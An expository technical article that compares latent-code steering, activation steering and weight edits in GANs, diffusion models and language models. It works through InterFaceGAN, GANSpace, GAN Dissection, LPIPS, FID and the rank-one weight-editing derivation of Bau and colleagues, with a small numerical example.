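# Editing a generative model's weights, compared with steering its latent codes or activations

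## What can be changed in a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images or text resembling its training examples. Training sets the network's weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that then stay the same for every image or sentence it produces. People often want something different from a trained model, but retraining it is slow and needs data. They can instead change the input, the intermediate results the network computes, or the weights.

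Suppose a user wants every horse drawn by an image generator to wear a hat, and the generator makes each picture from a list of random numbers, called its latent code. To edit the code, the user looks for a nearby code that gives the same horse with a hat on. If one exists, it changes only that picture, and the next horse needs its own adjustment. To edit the activations, the user runs the network halfway, replaces the numbers that describe the horse's head with numbers that describe a hat, and lets the network finish. The user or a program must find the head and repeat the replacement for every picture. To edit the weights, the user changes one layer so that the description of a horse's head leads to the description of a hat, then saves the model. New horses then have hats without further intervention. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) made this kind of edit in *Rewriting a Deep Generative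 Model*.

### A stack of layers

A generator is a trained network that turns an input, such as a random vector or a prompt, into an image or text. It consists of layers applied one after another, and most of them begin with the same operation:

$$y = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is the vector coming into the layer, $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a vector called the bias. A nonlinearity follows, such as one that sets every negative entry of $y$ to zero. The vectors $x$ and $y$ are activations, which differ from one input to the next, while $W$ and $b$ are weights. Without the nonlinearities, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the effect of a change would be easy to calculate in advance. Because of them, a small change in an early layer may transform the picture or disappear before it reaches the output.

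Most layers in GAN image generators are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location in a grid covering the image. In a picture of a horse, for example, a change to those weights applies to the sky and grass as well as the horse.

A generator is a function $G(z;\theta)$ of a latent code $z$ and all its weights $\theta$. One can split the network at any layer. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) denotes the activations at the split by $r = h(z)$ and the finished image by $f(r)$. Everything visible in the image has to pass through $r$, so it is a natural place to intervene.

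### Three families of models

A **generative adversarial network (GAN)** consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. Editing involves only the generator.

The most important GAN here is StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It has more than one kind of latent code. The random code $z$ is a vector of 512 numbers in a space called $\mathcal{Z}$. An eight-layer mapping network turns $z$ into a second 512-number vector, $w$, in a space called $\mathcal{W}$ (unrelated to the weight matrix $W$). The part of the network that makes the image starts from a fixed array and receives $w$ at each of its 18 layers. Each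 layer rescales every feature map, the grid of values for one feature across the picture, to zero mean and unit variance. It then multiplies the map by one number and adds another, both computed from $w$. These numbers are the layer's "style".

Mapping codes from $\mathcal{Z}$ into $\mathcal{W}$ helps with edits that move a code along a straight line. Codes in $\mathcal{Z}$ follow a fixed probability distribution. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, for example, there may be no region of $\mathcal{Z}$ that corresponds to them, and the mapping from codes to hair length has to curve to leave them out. Codes in $\mathcal{W}$ don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can straighten the mapping.

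*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) introduced a third space, $\mathcal{W}+$, in which each of the 18 layers has its own $w$, so a code contains 9,216 numbers. Abdal and colleagues searched for codes that reproduce given photographs. Searching $\mathcal{Z}$ or $\mathcal{W}$ directly did not give reasonable results, but in $\mathcal{W}+$ a generator trained only on human faces could reproduce cats, paintings and cars. However, when they blended the codes of two images from different non-face classes, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. A claim that no latent code produces a given image therefore needs to specify the space.

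**Text-to-image diffusion models** start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a prompt. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a series of vectors, roughly one per word. At each location in the image, the denoising network's cross-attention layers score how relevant each vector is, then add a mix of the prompt's content weighted by those scores. The word "horse" therefore enters the image through a fairly small set of weight matrices, which makes them an obvious target for an edit. Typing "a horse wearing a hat" is simpler than any of the three interventions, but it doesn't change what the model produces from other people's prompts.

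**Transformer language models** split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that the layers update in turn. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of the $Wx+b$ kind) transform each position on its own. Both add their output to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 is therefore still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it.

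### The three interventions defined

*Latent steering* moves the code and leaves the weights alone:

$$G(z;\theta)\;\rightarrow\;G(z+\alpha d;\theta)$$

where $d$ is a direction in the code space and $\alpha$ sets how far to go.

*Activation steering* changes activations while the model runs, again with fixed weights. In its commonest form it adds a vector:

$$f(h(z))\;\rightarrow\;f(h(z)+\alpha v)$$

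Other forms of activation steering remove part of an activation or overwrite it. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues overwrote the activations of selected units (single feature maps), setting some to zero to remove trees from church scenes and others to a constant to add doors.

A *weight edit* changes the stored numbers:

$$G(z;\theta)\;\rightarrow\;G(z;\theta+\Delta)$$

where someone has computed $\Delta$ to bring about a chosen change in behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning also ends in changed weights, but it gets there by further training on examples and usually moves many weights at once. The edits of interest here tend to be small and aimed at one layer or a few.

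At a single layer, steering changes the output from $Wx+b$ to $Wx+b+\alpha v$, while editing the weight matrix changes it to $(W+\Delta W)x+b$, which adds $\Delta W x$. The steering term $\alpha v$ is the same for every input, but $\Delta W x$ changes with $x$ and is zero for some inputs. A matrix edit can therefore, in principle, affect horses' heads but not church roofs, without a separate mechanism to tell them apart.

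| | Latent steering | Activation steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs it affects | The codes someone moves | Inputs run while it is switched on | Potentially all inputs, from then on |
| Whether the change depends on the input | No: the same shift for each code | No if it adds a vector; yes if it overwrites or removes | Yes for a change to $W$; no for a change to $b$ |
| Whether it persists in the saved model | No | No | Yes |
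| Whether its strength is adjustable | Yes, image by image | Yes, run by run | Yes, until someone saves the model |

The second row describes the change at the point of intervention, but the same change there can have different effects on the image. Bau and colleagues inserted the same 20 door units, at the same values, into different church scenes. When they did this on a building, the door that appeared matched it in size, orientation and material. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The later layers processed the same insertion differently depending on its surroundings, and the experiment did not establish how they suppressed the door in the sky.

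A weight edit stays in the model, whereas steering needs extra code at every run, so anyone who receives only the weights of a steered model gets the original behaviour. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare ways of adapting language models. They recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be temporary or conditional. They also consider fine-tuning hard to reverse. This is less of a problem for a computed edit, since anyone who keeps a copy of $\Delta$ can subtract it.

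Weight edits can have adjustable strength, just as steering can. Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, shift a generator's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+t\xi$, where $\xi$ is a fixed direction, and adjust $t$ to make a car's wheels larger or smaller. In practice, though, a saved edit has the same strength for every user, while steering strength can change between requests to the same running model.

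### How to tell whether an edit worked

A useful edit must succeed, generalize and cause little collateral change. *Success* means that the requested change appears. *Generalization* means that it also appears for inputs not used to compute the edit, such as horses in other poses. *Collateral change* is any other change in what the model generates. For example, an edit meant to put hats on horses may succeed on every horse but still be useless because it also puts hats on riders and fence posts.

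An edit's success rate should be compared with the unedited model's rate. When Bau and colleagues edited a face generator to produce more smiles, they ran a classifier over 10,000 images, and the unedited model already scored 78 per cent. To check for unintended changes, they masked out the mouth and measured how much the rest of each face differed from the original. The corresponding checks for a language model are whether it gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and answers unrelated questions as before.

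Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure collateral change, because blurring an image alters its look a great deal and its pixel values only slightly. The usual replacement is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It passes both images through a network trained for another task, usually classification, and compares the activations:

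$$d(I,I_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert s_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

For each layer $l$, the terms $\hat y$ and $\hat y_0$ are the two images' activations at location $(h,w)$, scaled to unit length. The vector $s_l$ weights the channels, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Identical images score zero.

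Zhang and colleagues fitted the channel weights in LPIPS to human judgments of which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original. Across their six test sets, people agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time. Pixel distance agreed with people 63.2 per cent of the time and classification networks without any fitting 67 to 69 per cent, so the networks close about a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement. The patches measured only 64 by 64 pixels, and the judgments mostly concern low-level appearance. A low LPIPS score is decent evidence that little changed, but a high score could mean either that the background was ruined or that its grass merely fell differently.

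Realism calls for a comparison between whole collections of images, and there the standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, generate 50,000 images and pass them through Inception, an image classifier. They take the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the resulting features, do the same for real images to get $m_w$ and $C_w$, and compute

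$$d^2=\lVert m-m_w\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID is still the most popular automatic measure, and a lower score is better. However, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) points to evidence that FID underrates diffusion models on faces compared with human viewers.

The formula uses only means and covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a bell-shaped cloud of points and a uniformly filled cube, which can share both and so have a distance of zero. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and optimized 512 images to match only the feature mean and covariance of a set of real photographs. The resulting images are unrecognizable but score 24.7, while held-out real photographs score 58.6. Sample size also affects the distance. In Chen's tests on another dataset, two sets of real images were 24.3 apart with 2,000 images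 each and 1.99 apart with 25,000 each.

FID is also hard to interpret for edited models because it measures distance from a set of real images. If those images contain no horses in hats, a flawless hat edit should make the score slightly worse. A rise in FID after an edit can therefore reflect both the requested change and any damage. Paired human judgments partly avoid this problem. For the smile edit, Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two images looked more realistic.

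Measures like these can rank interventions, but they don't establish when two interventions really differ or where the model stores a rule. The table lists the interventions as separate tools, yet adding a constant vector to a layer's output gives the same result as adding it to that layer's bias, so some steering vectors are equivalent to weight edits. And if a change to one layer puts hats on horses, the model may not have stored its rule about horses' heads in that layer. In the church door example, the layers after the intervention determined whether a door appeared at all.

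## Steering through latent codes and activations

Latent steering adds a direction $d$ to a code, but most directions are of little use. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *GANSpace* that a random direction in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ space changes pose and appearance together. Turning a head or adding a smile requires finding a direction that makes that change and not much else.

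### Finding directions in the code space

One way to find a direction for smiling is to compare the codes of smiling faces with the codes of other faces. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, did this with a method they named InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, and ran a separate network that scored each face for smile, age, gender, eyeglasses and pose. For each attribute they kept the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, on 70 per cent of those codes. The direction is the boundary's normal $n$, the vector of length one at right angles to it:

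$$z_{\text{edit}}=z+\alpha n$$

A positive $\alpha$ gives more of the attribute and a negative $\alpha$ gives less.

This only makes sense if a flat boundary separates the two groups. On held-out faces with extreme scores, the boundaries classified at least 95.6 per cent correctly for every attribute. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since the scoring network is unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces.

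A bigger problem is that attributes come tangled together. In the photographs used for training, older people are more often men and more often wear glasses, and the generator has picked this up. The normals for age and gender have a cosine of 0.49, where zero would mean that they are at right angles, and ageing a face also tended to make it male. Shen and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting from the age direction $n_1$ its projection onto the gender direction $n_2$:

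$$n_1-(n_1^{\top}n_2)\,n_2$$

The subtraction worked in Progressive GAN and in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{Z}$ space, but not in $\mathcal{W}$. In $\mathcal{W}$, moving along the age direction added eyeglasses even though that direction was almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Geometry in the code space therefore does not perfectly predict what will change in the picture.

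Zhuang, Koyejo and Schwing (2021), in *Enjoy Your Editing*, questioned whether one direction can suit every image. They trained a small network that computes a different direction for each latent code, and it succeeded on some images where a single shared direction had failed. This is still latent steering, because the generator's weights stay fixed.

Labels restrict the search to attributes that someone thought of in advance. GANSpace needs none. It relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues sampled many random codes $z$, computed the corresponding $w$ vectors and ran PCA on those. With the components as the columns of a matrix $V$, an edit is

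$$w'=w+Vx$$

where $x$ is a list of slider settings that start at zero. A person then moves each slider, looks at the result and gives it a name.

In a test on a cat generator, Härkönen and colleagues held the first 8 of the 512 PCA coordinates fixed and randomized the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat and its background changed. Randomizing only the first 8 did the reverse. The same test with eight random directions didn't separate these effects. Individual components can still mix several effects. In the face generator, the second component turned the head and changed gender, but when they applied it to only the first three layers, it mostly turned the head.

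BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of a chosen object class, requires an extra step. Its random codes vary equally in all directions, so PCA on the codes would find nothing. Härkönen and colleagues instead ran PCA on the outputs of an early layer. They then used linear regression to find, for each component $k$, the code direction $u_k$ that goes with it:

$$u_k=\arg\min_{u}\sum_j\left\lVert u\,x_j^k-z_j\right\rVert^2$$

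Here $x_j^k$ is the position of sample $j$ along component $k$.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, looked for directions whose effects are easy to distinguish from one another. They trained two things at once while the generator stayed frozen: a matrix $A$, whose $K$ columns are candidate directions, and a second network, the reconstructor. Each training example consists of an image from a random code $z$ and an image from the same code shifted by $\varepsilon$ along column $k$. The reconstructor receives both images and predicts which column produced the change and how large the shift was. Training minimizes

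$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\left[L_{cl}(k,\hat k)+\lambda L_r(\varepsilon,\hat\varepsilon)\right]$$

where $L_{cl}$ penalizes wrong guesses of the direction, $L_r$ penalizes errors in the size of the shift, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. If two columns both changed the lighting, the reconstructor would confuse them, so training pushes them apart. The columns also need a fixed length. Without that constraint they grew very long, because a huge shift sends almost every code to nearly the same picture, and this makes the direction trivial to recognize.

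The method found some edits that nobody had specified, including a BigGAN direction that removes the background. But people can't always interpret the directions that a network can distinguish. On faces, the reconstructor identified learned directions 90 per cent of the time and random ones 60 per cent of the time, but eleven human assessors judged only 30 per cent of the learned directions interpretable, compared with 29 per cent of the random ones. The difference was much larger on handwritten digits, where 47 per cent of the learned directions were judged interpretable, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones.

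Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2021), in *GAN Steerability Without Optimization*, computed directions from the generator's weights alone. Many generators begin with a layer that turns the code into a coarse grid, $Wz+b$, which in BigGAN measures 4 by 4. Moving everything in that grid one cell to the right should move the finished picture's contents by about a quarter of its width. If a matrix $P$ performs this move on the grid, the direction $q$ should make $W(z+q)+b$ as close as possible to $P(Wz+b)$, averaged over all codes. The best choice is

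$$q=\left(W^{\top}D^2W\right)^{-1}W^{\top}D^2(P-I)\,b$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that can ignore some cells, such as the left-hand column that the move leaves empty. Codes average to zero, so $b$ is the average grid and $(P-I)b$ is the difference between the moved average grid and the original. The formula is the least-squares answer to the question of which code shift $q$ produces that difference.

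Directions can also be computed from the weights, without changing them or choosing a transformation first. In the singular value decomposition $W=USV^{\top}$ of the first layer's weight matrix, the columns of $V$ are code directions, ranked by how much they change that layer's output. Computing all of them for one large version of BigGAN took 327 milliseconds, compared with 10 hours for Voynov and Babenko's method and 14 hours for GANSpace.

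### What latent steering can't reach

However someone finds the direction, the result is

$$G(z+\alpha d;\theta)=G(z';\theta),\qquad z'=z+\alpha d$$

The right-hand side is the unmodified generator applied to another code. Latent steering can therefore only produce images that the generator could already make, the set $\{G(z;\theta): z\in\mathcal{Z}\}$. If no code gives a horse with a hat, steering can't produce one. Letting the direction vary from code to code, as Zhuang and colleagues did, doesn't remove this limit.

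Steering can produce images that the generator would almost never produce by chance. Random codes follow a normal distribution, and Shen and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 units from a given boundary. When they moved codes beyond that distance, the faces stopped looking like the same person. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also found that moving a code far in a straight line distorts the image. They instead used a circular path that keeps the code's length constant, so that each code on it is as probable as the first. The images then stayed natural for longer.

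The set of images that steering can reach also depends on the latent space. Every code in $\mathcal{Z}$ has a counterpart in $\mathcal{W}$, and every code in $\mathcal{W}$ has one in $\mathcal{W}+$ (the same vector repeated for all 18 layers), but the reverse need not hold. When Härkönen and colleagues shifted only the first three layers, they moved to a code in $\mathcal{W}+$ whose image may have no code in $\mathcal{Z}$. Steering in $\mathcal{W}+$ is still limited to the images its codes can produce, but that set is larger.

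It is much harder to show that a particular image lies outside the set. Härkönen and colleagues describe combinations that StyleGAN seems not to allow. For example, their wrinkle direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face. This shows that one direction fails from those starting points, but another latent code could still produce a wrinkled child, even if a search doesn't find it.

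### Switching units off and on

An activation edit intervenes partway through the network, so an editor needs to know which activations to change. Bau and colleagues developed a procedure for finding them in *GAN Dissection*. They enlarged each unit's feature map to the size of the picture and marked the pixels where the map exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network, which labels the object at every pixel, supplied masks for tables, sofas and several hundred other classes. The researchers scored the match between a unit and an object by dividing the area where their masks overlap by the total area the two masks cover. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different shapes and colours, seen from different viewpoints, with a score of 0.34. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas.

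A match is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues set units to zero or to a fixed high value and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Objects usually depended on several units, and there were too many possible sets of 20 to try them all, so they gave each unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1. They adjusted the strengths by gradient descent to maximize the effect on the object, with a penalty to keep the strengths small. The units with the highest strengths formed the set.

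In a generator trained on images of conference rooms, zeroing 20 units removed most people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs got smaller or sparser but rarely vanished. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator never learned chairs as optional, because the training data contains hardly any conference rooms without them. But other units may also contribute to chairs, so zeroing 20 may have been too few, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

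Removing units can also repair a model. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes identifying 20 units that activated on visible flaws, then set them to zero. On images that strongly activated those units, FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4 per cent of the time.

### An editable layer in diffusion models

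A diffusion model has no single short code comparable to StyleGAN's $w$. Its denoising network is usually a U-Net, which compresses the noisy image into a small grid with many channels and then expands it again. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found that changing the activations at the narrowest point can edit the image while the model stays frozen. They named these activations h-space. Although the name suggests latent steering, this is activation steering as defined here, because the network computes the activations $h_t$ from the noisy image at each step $t$.

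The edit replaces $h_t$ with $h_t+\Delta h_t$ during part of the denoising process. Each denoising step first predicts the clean image and then adds back some of the predicted noise. Kwon and colleagues used the shifted activations for the first part only:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon(x_t\mid h_t+\Delta h_t)\big)+D_t\big(\epsilon(x_t\mid h_t)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the network's noise prediction, $P_t$ is the clean image computed from it, $D_t$ is the noise term and $\alpha_{t-1}$ comes from the noise schedule. Using the shifted activations in only one of the terms $P_t$ and $D_t$ requires two passes through the network at each step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) used them in both terms, which takes one pass, and found that editing still works but with a weaker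 effect.

The same shift has a similar effect on different images, a longer shift has a stronger effect, and adding two shifts produces both changes. Kwon and colleagues found their shifts by optimizing the picture to match a text description. Haas and colleagues showed that PCA also works, as it does in StyleGAN. In a face model, it found directions for pose, gender, age and smiling. Recent work still builds on this layer; *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), for example, applies it to artistic style. But according to *SCALEX* (2025), activations there are noisy and vary with the denoising step, with early steps influencing coarse features and later steps influencing fine detail.

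H-space also doesn't capture everything in the picture. When Haas and colleagues swapped these activations between two generated portraits, features such as gender swapped but the backgrounds didn't. U-Nets have skip connections, which bypass the narrowest point and carry information directly from the compressing half to the expanding half.

### Leaving the normal range

Shifting the code always gives activations that the generator could have produced without editing, because $h(z+\alpha d)$ is the output of the first layers for another code. An activation edit gives $h(z)+\alpha v$, which may not be the output for any code. For example, a layer with 512 units on an 8-by-8 grid outputs 32,768 numbers. If a code of 512 numbers determines them all, the possible outputs form a surface of at most 512 dimensions in a 32,768-dimensional space. Nearly every arbitrary change to the activations moves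 them off that surface.

An activation edit can give the later layers an input unlike anything they processed in training. This lets it produce images that latent steering can't, but it can also ruin an image. Haas and colleagues compared PCA directions in h-space with random directions of the same length. The random ones barely changed the image when short and quickly degraded it when long. Even meaningful directions can fail on a particular image. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) obtains shared directions by averaging those of many images, and the average sometimes points away from the changes that are natural for one of them. In a U-Net, the edited activations also conflict with the skip connections at the first edited step, because these still carry features of the unedited image.

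Unusual activations can still produce an ordinary image. Zeroing the tree units in a church scene may produce activations that no latent code produces, but the generator often makes churches without trees. The later layers can also cancel a change, as they did when Bau and colleagues activated door units in the sky.

### Steering a language model

In language models the usual method again starts from two contrasting groups of examples. To make a model more flattering, an experimenter collects a set $P$ of texts that show flattery and a set $N$ of similar texts that don't. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream $a_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and subtracts one mean from the other:

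$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}a_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}a_\ell(x)$$

During later runs, code attached to the model adds the vector at that layer:

$$a_\ell\;\rightarrow\;a_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$$

The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$, and a negative value should make the model less flattering. Activation Addition, an early version, uses the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages over many examples. Averaging helps because whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. Anything else that differs between them stays in the vector, so if the flattering texts are also longer, the vector may lengthen the answers too. Age and eyeglasses were entangled in the same way in InterFaceGAN.

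The simple difference has performed well compared with more elaborate ways of choosing a vector. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues in which this method steered better than sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate features.

However, using a fixed vector limits how well steering can work. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CAA with a trained network that takes an activation and a written instruction and computes a replacement activation. The tests covered three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The trained network got the highest trait scores on all three models. One explanation is that the right change depends on what the model is processing, which a fixed vector ignores. But the network also learned from about 270,000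 source examples, while CAA's vectors for these traits came from 512 each. The scores also average only the answers that a judge model rated above 40 for coherence, so a method could make many answers incoherent without its score showing it.

### A vector that is always on

Suppose a company adds the same vector to its language model's activations at layer 10, at every token, for every user, and never turns it off. This is still steering by the definitions used here, because the stored weights don't change.

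If a company adds the steering vector $\alpha v$ to a layer's output on every input, the model gives the same answers as it would if the company added $\alpha v$ to the layer's bias. (Some language models, including Llama, have no bias at that point, so the company would first have to add one.) No test of the answers could therefore distinguish steering from the weight edit, and the two differ only in where the company keeps the change. Ostermann and colleagues advise making changes this global and lasting in the weights.

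The equivalence holds only if the intervention is constant. If the company adds the vector while the model writes its answer but not while it reads the prompt, a fixed bias can't reproduce the effect, because a bias applies at every token. A fixed bias also can't reproduce a strength that changes from one user to the next.

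## Rewriting one rule in a generator's weights

A change to a layer's weight matrix can put hats on horses' heads without changing the fence behind them, which a constant vector cannot do. Bau and colleagues showed how to compute such a change from one or a few edited examples.

### Matching the examples and changing nothing else

Suppose a user picks a few latent codes $z_i$, looks at the images that the original weights $\theta_0$ produce, and specifies how those images should look instead. Call these targets $x_{*i}$. The new weights should reproduce the targets and leave everything else alone:

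$$\theta_1=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_z\left[\ell\big(G(z;\theta_0),G(z;\theta)\big)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\ell\big(x_{*i},G(z_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a perceptual distance between two images. The first term penalizes differences between the images that the old and new models generate from the same random codes. The second penalizes failure to match the targets, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

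The obvious approach, adjusting all the weights by gradient descent, can overfit the edited pictures. StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN and the model Bau and colleagues mostly edited, has 30 million weights, and a handful of pictures is far too few to determine them. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that reproduce the edited pictures but still draw every other horse without a hat. The first term doesn't help, since it penalizes hats on other horses along with every other change.

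Generalization therefore has to come from limiting how the weights can change. Bau and colleagues changed only one layer and compared its output with a target output instead of comparing finished images. They also restricted the change within the layer to one or a few directions, which they derived by treating the layer as a memory.

### A layer as a memory

A convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 kernel might turn 512 feature maps into 256. At each location, its input is a vector of 512 numbers, the key $k$. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix $W$, with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, to get the value $v$, a 3-by-3 patch of 256 features. It then adds up the overlapping patches from neighbouring locations. This is ordinary convolution with the weights rearranged into a matrix.

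Bau and colleagues found that in a generator trained on churches, a single key matches similar places in many images. When they rendered a single value with all other locations set to zero, the generator drew a small piece of a shape. Changing a key's value should therefore change what the generator draws wherever that key matches.

The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates from the 1970s. If the keys have length one and are all at right angles to one another, the matrix

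$$W=\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}$$

recalls every value exactly. Multiplying it by $k_j$ gives $v_j$, because $k_i^{\top}k_j$ is zero for every other key. However, a space of $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ keys at right angles. To store more, one has to accept some error and choose the matrix that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

$$W_0=\arg\min_W\sum_i\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2$$

Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values as the columns of $V$. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the standard least-squares condition

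$$W_0KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$$

### Deriving the update

Now the user wants the key $k_*$, say a horse's head, to return a new value $v_*$, a head with a hat. The new matrix $W_1$ should return that value exactly and keep the error on the stored pairs as small as possible:

$$W_1=\arg\min_W\lVert V-WK\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1k_*=v_*$$

The standard tool for a problem with an exact constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an unknown number that measures how hard the constraint pulls on the solution. There is one for each entry of $v_*$, and together they form a column vector $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

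$$W_1KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Write $C$ for $KK^{\top}$. The least-squares condition says that $VK^{\top}$ equals $W_0C$, so

$$W_1C=W_0C+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$, and using the fact that $C$ is symmetric, gives the update:

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The change is one column vector times one row vector, so it is a rank-one update. To find $\Lambda$, multiply both sides by $k_*$ and require the result to be $v_*$:

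$$\Lambda=\frac{v_*-W_0k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. The matrix $C$ records how large each input feature tends to be and which features tend to occur together. It doesn't depend on the edit, so an editor can compute it once per layer and reuse it.

For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$. A horse's head in another picture has a key similar to $k_*$, so this number is large and the head gets most of the change. The number should be close to zero for a patch of sky.

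The stored values $V$ don't appear in the final formula. If $V$ is defined as the layer's current outputs, $W_0K$, the same derivation gives the edit that changes those outputs least. The formula is therefore valid even if training never stored key-value pairs.

### An example with two keys

Suppose the stored keys are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and $W_0$ is the identity matrix, so each key returns itself. The user wants $k_*=(1,0)$ to return $(1,2)$. Then

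$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and $C^{-1}k_*=(1,-1)$. The difference between the wanted and current values is $(0,2)$, and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$ is 1, so $\Lambda=(0,2)$. The update is

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to $(1,0)$, it adds $(0,2)$, as required. Applied to $(1,1)$, it adds $(0,0)$, so the other stored pair is untouched.

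A naive update would use $k_*$ itself as the row direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This also fixes $(1,0)$, but it changes the output for $(1,1)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$ because the two keys overlap. $C^{-1}$ corrects for the overlap.

The correction can't always be perfect. If the memory also holds the key $(0,1)$, there are three keys in two dimensions, and the formula gives

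$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit still succeeds, but it now adds $(0,1)$ to the output for $(1,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ to the output for $(0,1)$. These changes have a total squared error of 2, compared with 4 for the naive update. In a real layer, each key has 512 numbers and every location of every image has a key, so an edit always involves this kind of compromise.

### From a matrix to a working layer

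A layer in a real generator also has a bias, a nonlinearity, normalization and StyleGAN's style scaling. Let $f(k;W)$ stand for all of these steps together. There is no longer a formula for $\Lambda$, but Bau and colleagues kept the direction $d=C^{-1}k_*$ and searched for the $\Lambda$ that brings the output closest to the target:

$$\Lambda_1=\arg\min_\Lambda\lVert v_*-f(k_*;W_0+\Lambda d^{\top})\rVert$$

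A hat covers more than one location, so an edit usually involves several keys. Each key $k_{*i}$ has its own direction $d_i=C^{-1}k_{*i}$. If $S$ of these directions form the columns of a matrix $D_S$, the update becomes $\Lambda_SD_S^{\top}$, where $\Lambda_S$ also has $S$ columns. The update therefore has rank at most $S$.

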